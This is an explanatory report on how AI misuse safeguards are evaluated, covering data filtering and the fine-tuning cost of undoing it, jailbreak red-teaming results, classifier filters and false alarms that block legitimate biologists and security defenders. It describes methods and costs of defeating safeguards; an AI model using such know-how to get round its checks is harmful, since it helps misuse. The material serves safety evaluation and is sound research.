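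Even rare labeling errors weaken the filter considerably. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing much more text. Larger models can still learn most of the safe knowledge from the remaining text, although Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filtering reduced performance somewhat everywhere.

### Isolating or suppressing knowledge during training

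Shilov and colleagues start from the assumption that some hazardous text will always get past the labels. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject:

1. When the model trains on text labeled hazardous, only the reserved weights change.
2. When it trains on text labeled safe, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
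3. Text with no clear label trains the whole network.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Unlabeled hazardous text still tends to change mainly the reserved weights, because those already handle the subject. Deleting those weights therefore removes some of what the model learned from the unlabeled text.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia with biology as the subject to remove. Restoring the lost performance took 92 million tokens of biology text, about seven times the 13 million needed after RMU. Ordinary filtering did about as well. Recovery took 85 million tokens when the filter removed only biology articles, and 92 million when it also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

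Masking does less damage than filtering to performance on other subjects. At any given level of that performance, the masked model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. Masking required about 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. These models are very small, and the technique needs testing on larger ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with repeated unlearning in *DETER*. They again use medicine as a stand-in for hazardous information, and remove the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. Gradient ascent alone would soon wreck the model's other abilities, but the ordinary training between these steps maintains them.

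They measured how many tokens of medical papers it took before each model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
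| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed more than 20 times as much further training as document filtering alone. Its error on general text was almost the same as the unfiltered model's, though it did slightly worse on biology than the filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and more token filtering at that size.

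DETER's lead over token filtering is less secure than the table suggests. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack, the two methods ended up about equal on medical questions at both sizes they checked. They also acknowledge that all these budgets are small. Two million tokens is 0.010% of the tokens used in the model's original training.

### Models of DNA and proteins

Some dual-use models don't work in English at all. Evo 2 reads and writes DNA sequences, and the ESM models do the same with proteins, using letters for the chemical units. A tester can't ask such a model a multiple-choice question or see whether it refuses a request. Three other kinds of test take their place:

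- **Sequence prediction.** The tester measures how well the model predicts the letters of real viral sequences. A common measure is perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better.
- **Mutation effects.** The model scores many altered versions of a protein, and the tester compares its ranking with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.
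- **Probes.** The tester trains a simple program on a few labeled examples to predict a property, such as how harmful a virus is, from the model's activations.

None of these measures the ability to cause harm, and sequence prediction can be especially misleading. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 models of DNA and RNA on classifying viruses and, where their design allowed it, on generating sequences. Models that predicted sequences well (those with low perplexity) often generated sequences that failed checks of biological function. The paper also found that the diversity of the training data mattered more than the number of parameters. Retraining one small model on more diverse data improved its results by 67.5%. This gives reason to expect that filtering will work, but also that an attacker can gain a lot by training the model on the removed data.

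Filtering is the usual safeguard for these models. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exclusion made ESM3-open much worse at predicting mutation effects in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

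*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tests how well data exclusion holds up in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Its framework, BioRiskEval, includes all three kinds of test.

In one experiment, researchers trained the model on viruses from a single genus but held back one species. Within 50 training steps, it predicted the held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences of a kind it had seen in its original training. This took 0.72 hours on an H100, a processor common in AI data centers. Held-back genera were much harder to predict. A thousand steps reduced perplexity (lower means better prediction) by about 20% in one family of viruses, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. Filtering out one species therefore gives little protection if its close relatives are available,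 but a wider exclusion forces an attacker to find more data.

Further training Evo 2 on viral sequences raised its average correlation for mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164 and took 28.9 processor-hours. The new correlation is close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers didn't filter out these viruses. A probe on the original Evo 2 reached 0.159 without this training.

Wei and colleagues interpret the probe result as a sign that Evo 2 already contained the knowledge despite the filter. This is only partly convincing, because Llama, a language model with no training on DNA sequences, achieved roughly two-thirds of the result on the same probe. Evo 2 did 52.8% better, which implies a correlation of about 0.10 for Llama. On a test of how harmful influenza strains are to mice, Evo 2's correlation was 0.46 at its best layer, 77% higher than Llama's, but that test had only 369 examples,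 all from one type of virus.

Even the improved correlations are modest, and Wei and colleagues say that their findings don't directly indicate a real-world threat. They also had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. ESM-2 is a different kind of model trained on different data, so matching its score doesn't prove that Evo 2 recovered everything the filter removed.

### A matched test on protein models

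Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models from scratch with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and their widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. They trained every model for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens.

At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of laboratory measurements on viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the correlation fell by 0.068, and smaller models showed no significant change. Filtering barely changed performance on other proteins.

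The effect grows because the filtered models improve less on viral proteins as they get larger. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, both kinds of model gained about 0.23.

The loss varied widely between viruses. Most of it came from retroviruses, where the correlation fell by 0.342, compared with only 0.018 in the family that includes influenza viruses. Maiwald and colleagues found that the unfiltered model was best at retroviruses to begin with, so its performance had the furthest to fall there. A developer worried about a particular family therefore needs the result for that family as well as the average.

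Filtering more widely helped, but not in proportion to the data removed. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest (4.8% of the data instead of 0.11%) and had about 1.6 times the effect on viral sequence prediction at 650 million parameters. The extra effect was larger in bigger models.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the withheld sequences. The largest needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations) to match its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral proteins. At $4 an hour for an H100, that much computing costs about $47–79. Recovering mutation-effect prediction took roughly a third as much computing. In the 650-million-parameter models, the added training made predictions for other proteins slightly worse, but this loss was small compared with the attacker's gain.

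Even training on permitted data can restore some of the lost capability. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its gap with the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

Their evidence has limits. They trained each model only once, so some differences between sizes could be due to chance. They used only one model family, which performs worse on viral proteins than its rivals, and trained it for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2. Longer training would probably have increased the effect of filtering, which was still growing when they stopped.

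### The most durable safeguard, for under $100

Maiwald and colleagues describe strict data filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard yet developed for open-weight models, although they estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. The alternatives cost even less to undo.

The estimate starts from the 17 hours that O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took on two H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues treat this as the total for four training runs, which makes one full run close to 10 processor-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour. The original wording could also mean 17 hours for each run, which would cost $170. The lower estimate is probably right, because the standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token puts the attack at about 13 exaFLOPs, or a little over $40 at the rates Maiwald and colleagues use for their own models.

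The estimate is for the attack that was run, and fully restoring the lost performance may cost more. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues claim only that their models resisted up to that point.

It also assumes that the attacker has the data and the skill. Maiwald and colleagues note that a suitable dataset may not always be available and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. For protein models, it is reasonable to leave out the work of collecting data because most relevant sequences are public. For a language model, someone would have to find and sort thousands of technical papers. O'Brien and colleagues could skip that work because WMDP's creators had already done it.

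Larger models cost more to train further. One a hundred times as large as O'Brien and colleagues' would cost about $5,000 for the same number of tokens. It would also need many processors working together, which takes more expertise. The cost and expertise might deter a lone amateur, but $5,000 is a small sum for an organized group.

Recovery costs from different experiments are hard to compare because researchers use different tests of recovery.

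| Work | Largest model | What they withheld | How they judged recovery | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Hazardous biology | Hazardous-biology questions | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Predicting biology text | 85–92 million tokens with filtering |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical text | 0.10 million tokens with filtering, 2.09 million with DETER |
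| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins | 14–24 exaFLOPs, or $47–79 |

By the same rule of thumb, undoing DETER in a billion-parameter model costs about four cents, and undoing document filtering in that experiment about a fifth of a cent. These figures are much lower than O'Brien and colleagues' partly because the models are smaller, but probably also because the test is easier to pass. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas answering medical questions requires knowing the facts. Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. Once the DETER models could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, they still answered medical questions less accurately than models with filtering alone. The 20-to-1 ratio between the two costs is useful for comparing methods within the experiment,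 but it doesn't reliably indicate what an attack on a large model would cost.

### Do larger models take more work to restore?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering removes more capability from larger language models, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for protein models. They disagree about how hard it is to restore that capability.

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training, as a proportion of their original training, to catch up after filtering. Maiwald and colleagues found that this proportion rose with model size. They had expected larger models to need fewer tokens because they learn more from each one. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind.

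The results conflict partly because the teams set up their comparisons differently. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more original training data, so the total they divide by grows quickly with model size. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. A fixed amount of further training would therefore be a smaller proportion for larger models in the first experiment and the same proportion for every model in the second.

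This can't explain everything, because the number of tokens also followed different patterns. With document filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's models needed slightly fewer tokens as they grew, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. In the protein models, the number at least doubled between 150 million and 650 million parameters. It may have stopped rising after that. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much computing per token as the 650-million one, and after adjusting for that, their ranges overlap.

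The subject may matter too. Ordinary web text contains a lot of language that helps a model learn medicine, while knowledge of one viral family seems to transfer poorly to others. This is only a guess, and testing it would require running the same experiment on several subjects with the same training schedule.

The total computing matters more to an attacker's budget than the proportion does. The total rises with model size in both the protein models and Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models, because a larger model takes more computing to process each token. But a developer's budget also rises with model size, and it rises faster when the training data grows too. Nobody has tested whether either pattern continues at the size of today's leading models.

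### Testing a filter without an unfiltered twin

The matched experiment is convincing because the two models differ only in their training data, but few developers of large models can afford it. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training a model, while the experiment requires training a second model on unfiltered data. The test would therefore take more than a hundred times as much computing as the safeguard. It would also produce a more dangerous model, which the developer would have to protect from theft.

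Researchers can save compute by running the matched experiment on a series of small models and seeing how the effect changes with size, as Rathi and Radford did. Small models may be too weak to score above chance on a benchmark, so Glarou and Jaggi measure how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, which can change even when the number of right answers doesn't. The trend may not continue in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples the filter misses.

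A developer can also run a relearning test by training a copy of the finished model on the withheld documents. This may reveal knowledge that got past the filter, and it helps estimate how much training is needed to restore the filtered knowledge in the full-size model. The trained copy can also serve as a rough substitute for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford think developers could restore filtered knowledge this way reasonably efficiently, for example to make a version for approved users.

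Selective gradient masking gives the developer two closely matched models to compare without a second training run. The model still has the hazardous knowledge before the developer deletes the reserved weights, and should lack it afterward. The comparison isn't perfect, because masking changes how the whole network learns, but the match is much closer than with another company's model.

If none of this is possible, a developer can still compare the filtered model with other models of similar general ability, as Wei and colleagues did with Evo 2. The developer can also have experts label a random sample of the training documents and count how many hazardous ones the filter missed. This doesn't measure what the model learned, but it is cheap, and the developer can do it before spending anything on training.

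## How are prompt filters and output filters tested?

Unlike data filtering, prompt filters and output filters leave the capability in the model. Knowledge benchmarks often don't trigger these filters, so testers measure how much dangerous help gets through, how much effort an attacker needs to get it, and how much legitimate work the filters block.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The simplest test uses requests that people have already labeled as dangerous or harmless. The tester runs them through the filter and calculates two rates:

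detection rate = dangerous requests flagged / all dangerous requests

false-alarm rate = harmless requests flagged / all harmless requests

A filter usually gives each request a score and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. To compare two filters fairly, the tester adjusts their thresholds until both have the same false-alarm rate.

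Dangerous requests are rare, so even a very accurate filter mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose 10 requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Out of a million requests, it flags about 10 dangerous ones and 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged requests are dangerous. A developer who closed every flagged account would ban roughly 100 innocent people for each attacker.

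Catching the last 1% of attacks would hardly change the share of flagged requests that are dangerous. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it much more, to about 9%.

A test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests hides the problem. With 1,000 of each, the same filter would flag 990 dangerous requests and one harmless one, so 99.9% of its flags would be correct. Developers should report the percentage of dangerous requests flagged and the percentage of harmless requests flagged separately. The share of correct flags is informative only if the test has a realistic mix of requests.

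Testers also need different data for the two rates. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so the share of it that a filter blocks is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. But nobody knows how many dangerous requests the filter missed, so testers estimate the detection rate from attacks they write or collect, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well those attacks represent real ones.

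### Hours to a universal jailbreak

An attacker who gets blocked can try something else. Developers therefore use red teams, people who attempt to defeat the safeguards, and record how much effort it takes them to succeed. Red teams mostly look for a universal jailbreak, a single way of asking that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of dangerous requests. Someone trying to make a weapon would need answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one is much less useful.

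The best-known result comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. On the second, an expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Still, AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

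Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that his AISI red team needed five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models don't seem to be automatically safer. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into safeguards.

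AISI's blog listed no second trends report as of late October 2026, and the newer results concern cyberattacks rather than biology. In spring 2026, AISI's red team got past the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Indian Express. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what seems to be the same attack, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

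OpenAI searched harder for jailbreaks before its next release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 processor-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one processor for 80 years. According to a summary of the card by Penligent, a security vendor, AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. Penligent adds that the testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning more inside access than an ordinary user has.

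The time therefore seems to have stayed at hours since 2025 instead of continuing to rise. That may still be progress, because cyber safeguards used to be weaker than biological ones. The red teams have also improved. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A filter could improve a lot while the recorded time stayed the same, because the attackers had better tools.

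The number of hours also depends on the red team's skill and access, and on what counts as success. It measures the time needed to discover a jailbreak, which only the first attacker has to spend. If that attacker publishes the jailbreak, the next one may need only minutes, as with the first system in AISI's comparison. Estimating risk from these hours requires further assumptions about who the attackers are.

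### How good are the answers that get through?

A model that stops refusing may still give a wrong or useless answer. AISI warns that its compliance figures don't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. So testers also compare the answers that get past the safeguards with those the model gives without them.

Getting around a filter can make the model worse at the task itself, because whatever confuses the filter may also confuse the model. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. Ordinary capability benchmarks can measure it:

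1. Ask the model safe questions with known answers, and record its accuracy.
2. Ask the same questions again in the form that the jailbreak requires.
3. Compare the two scores.

Capability benchmarks are convenient because nobody has to handle dangerous material and a program can grade the answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to test two jailbreaks that had worked against an earlier Anthropic filter. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its above-chance score with the first jailbreak and 49% with the second.

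The first jailbreak would leave an attacker with a poor assistant, but the second might leave a useful one. The size of the difference worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers can find jailbreaks with a lower tax. AISI's experience supports this concern, since its universal jailbreaks extracted information nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. A developer therefore can't count on the tax as a safeguard and has to measure it for each new jailbreak.

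A multiple-choice benchmark may also misjudge how much a jailbreak degrades long answers. A model that can still pick the right option might lose track of a procedure with thirty steps, so Cunningham and colleagues also grade dangerous answers directly. A language model writes a rubric (a list of criteria) for each question, and further runs of a model check how many criteria an answer meets. The answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as the unsafeguarded model's answer. If the unsafeguarded model's answer met 16, a jailbroken answer would need to meet at least eight.

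There is no evidence that answers become dangerous when they meet half the criteria, although half is a convenient threshold. An answer that met seven criteria would count as safe even if it included the one fact the attacker was missing, while one that met eight would count as unsafe even though it might leave out an essential step. AISI's tests of laboratory protocols have a more meaningful threshold. On its 10-point scale, a score below five means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component, and AISI checked selected protocols in a real laboratory. This takes much more work, but it connects the score to whether the instructions could succeed.

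### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about which content is allowed or forbidden. The company used it to generate artificial examples, then used those to train one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. The original system refused 0.38% of requests from real users and added 23% to the computing needed to run the model.

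Later testing exposed a weakness in this design. Each classifier saw only one side of the conversation, so the system could miss an exchange that looked dangerous only when someone read both sides together. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, fixed this and then made the filter cheaper:

- An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, and keeps checking as the model writes. This cost 50% more than the previous system.
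- In the two-stage version, a smaller classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a better one. Because the first stage only refers cases onward, its false alarms don't block anyone.
- The production version replaces the first stage with a probe on the model's own activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights.

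A probe uses little enough compute to run on every token. In one example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The red team had to find a single jailbreak that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it passed the half-score rule on more than five of the questions.

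| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (previous system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

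The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the production version. It found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak passed the half-score rule on all eight questions. Anthropic measured the refusal rate in a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the filter scored real traffic in the background. The new system needs much less computation than the previous one. If the previous system needed about as much as the 2025 original, the new one adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

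The evidence for better robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the previous system's rate, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. Even if the new filter were no better, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by luck. That calculation treats attempts as independent, but red-teamers build on what they have already tried. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments to red-teamers partway through the series.

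The zero for the two-stage system deserves particular caution because experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The same could happen to the production version.

The false-alarm rate also improved less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 original, but the previous system in their comparison refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The production filter's main achievement is keeping a similar false-alarm rate while using a small fraction of the compute.

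### Comparing different companies' safeguards

Anthropic's tests compare versions of its own filter, while FAR.AI, the research organization that argues for publishing results with and without safeguards, compares companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models in July 2026 across five threat domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

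They assembled jailbreaks from publicly known components, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
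| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The last two costs come from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). They are statistical lower bounds for someone using the same toolkit. A different kind of attack might cost less, and spending more might not help if nothing in the toolkit works.

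More than three-quarters of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok. The gap between models is too wide to be due to chance or the choice of threshold. It also limits how much the better filters help, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can use another company's model.

Progress also varied by domain within a single company. The expert-guided attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other domains. A single safety score would hide these differences, so developers should report each domain separately.

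Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to find an attack that works. They describe their test as a minimum standard. A model that fails has weaker safeguards than its competitors have already deployed, but a model can pass without being secure. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, although AISI had found some for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the launch. OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreaks it heard about, and AISI's experts had better access and could adapt their attacks.

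The MLCommons benchmark uses a paired test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight open-weight models 264 hazardous prompts, first plainly and then as jailbreaks. MLCommons is a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Its main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers to jailbreaks

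Unsafe answers rose on average from 11.08% to 18.65%. For indiscriminate weapons, the category closest to biological and chemical attacks, they rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. The 3.65% probably represents only seven answers, since the benchmark ran 24 plain prompts per category on eight models.

The three smallest models account for nearly all of the average gap. Their mean gap was about 21 points, which implies that the five larger models averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognized the jailbreaks, they may have misinterpreted the altered prompts, or the automated judge may have misinterpreted their answers. Maple and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. They recommend reading such scores alongside capability scores.

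The judge's errors are a serious problem. Compared with human labels, the judge rated 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. If those rates applied to the whole benchmark, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of every model's answers, even if all of them were safe. The benchmark's unsafe rates were far lower. Either the human-labeled answers were harder to judge than the rest, or 37.9% is the share of flagged answers that were safe. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise, and that warning seems justified.

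Because these are open-weight models, the results probably reflect refusal training more than any filter. But the paired design would work just as well for testing a filter. It separates a system that was already giving bad answers from one whose answers a jailbreak can change.

These studies also define success differently. Anthropic's strictest measure requires all eight answers at half the normal detail, while FAR.AI requires answers to more than 75% of the requests in a domain. A common scale would make results easier to compare. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum has released a first framework for rating how severe a cyber jailbreak is.

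### Why standard attack sets flatter a filter

Developers can train filters on public attacks, so a high detection rate may show only that the filter recognizes those attacks. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly for this reason, so they adapted the ideas behind them. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, partly to prevent developers from tuning to them.

Keeping test attacks out of the training data helps, but other choices can still favor the filter. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. The best version let through about 1.4% of the attacks. But when they combined classifiers, they chose the weights that gave the best results on this same test data. This probably made little difference, because equal weights did almost as well. A bigger limitation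 is that red-teamers can't adapt recorded attacks to the filter, so the live red-teaming matters more.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on that set, but outsiders can't tell how closely the set resembles the attacks OpenAI used in training. An attacker also needs only one reliable method, which an average across many attacks can hide.

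Some test sets are too easy even for a filter that has never seen them. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that probes scored almost perfectly on several public safety datasets after training on just 32 labeled examples. In many of these datasets, the harmful examples use different words from the harmless ones. A filter can score well by detecting those words, but still miss attacks that avoid them and block harmless questions that contain them, such as a doctor's.

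One set of harder tests uses pairs of requests that differ only in the part that makes one harmful and the other harmless. In one pair, both requests ask about printing banknotes, but the harmless one specifies stage money. The jailbreak dataset puts both requests of each pair into the same jailbreak. A filter that flags anything resembling a jailbreak can't tell them apart, so the test shows whether a filter has learned to recognize danger or just strange formatting.

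Wu and Wei score each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. This score works for comparing probes, but a developer shouldn't choose a filter by it alone. Suppose every attack scored higher than 99% of harmless requests but lower than the remaining 1%. The probe would get 99% on this measure, but with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would catch no attacks.

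### The cost to biologists and defenders

A filter's false-alarm rate across all traffic can hide a much higher rate for people in a few professions. Most people who use a chatbot for recipes or spreadsheets will never trigger a filter for biological weapons. Suppose 0.5% of requests are about biology, and all the false alarms fall on them. An overall rate of 0.05% would mean the filter wrongly blocks one in ten biology requests. The true figure depends on the traffic, but testers can't rule out such a high rate from the overall rate alone.

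Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with separate classifiers. All had the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. A test of a filter therefore also needs questions near the boundary between harmless and harmful, ideally real requests from working biologists and security staff, and a separate false-alarm rate for each group.

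Cybersecurity is especially difficult because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI says that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. It concedes that they can hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Much of the increase may be false alarms. If the old filter already caught more than a tenth of the truly dangerous activity, ten times as many blocks on the same traffic must include more harmless work than before.

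These false alarms can also make people less safe. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. If a filter stops a defender from fixing a flaw, an attacker can still exploit it using another model or none. AISI points out that misuse is easier to block in fields with few legitimate uses, so using a strict biology filter for cybersecurity would block a lot of useful work.

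OpenAI reserves the most sensitive capabilities for defenders it trusts. This helps security companies and established laboratories, which can prove who they are. It probably does less for students or for volunteers who maintain free software, so developers should also measure how often their filters block unapproved people doing the same work.

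## When does a failed attack count as evidence of safety?

A failed attack may mean that the safeguard is strong or that the attack was weak, as FAR.AI's and AISI's different results on GPT-5.6 Sol suggest.

The performance a tester recovers from a safeguarded model is a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. If the tester's best attack raises the model's score from 26% to 34%, an attacker can reach at least 34%, and perhaps much more. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains why trying more prompts can't rule out a stronger attack. There are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so nobody can search them all, and some attackers can change the model as well as the prompt.

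A failed attack is still some evidence of safety, but how much depends on how likely the attack was to succeed against a weak safeguard. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard is weak, and assumes that no attack would defeat a strong one. The failure of an attack that defeats 90% of weak safeguards would lower the chance that this one is weak to about 9%, while the failure of an attack that defeats only 20% of them would lower it only to about 44%.

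### What a tester has to state

Readers can judge a failed attack only if they know what went into it:

- the access: whether the attacker could only send prompts, or could also fine-tune the model or alter its weights, and which filters were on
- the budget, in hours, computing and money
- the attackers' skill, both with AI models and in the hazardous subject
- the data they had, especially any correct answers or hazardous documents
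- the stopping rule, meaning when they would give up

Testers often neglect the question of when to stop an attack. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that researchers usually test defenses against harmful fine-tuning with a fixed amount of training, although anyone who has the weights can keep training. They tested six defenses on four open-weight models, continuing the attack for three passes through the training data. In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. One defense still kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks restored harmfulness only by damaging the model's general ability. But a developer who stopped early could have reported many of these runs as successful defenses.

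Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing begins. The description would cover the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares it to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial. The proposal comes from a master's project, and nobody has shown that it improves tests, but the reasoning is sound, because a developer who describes the attacker after testing can always pick one who would have failed.

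### What 300 failures can prove

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If all 300 attempts fail, the bound is 3/300, or about 1%.

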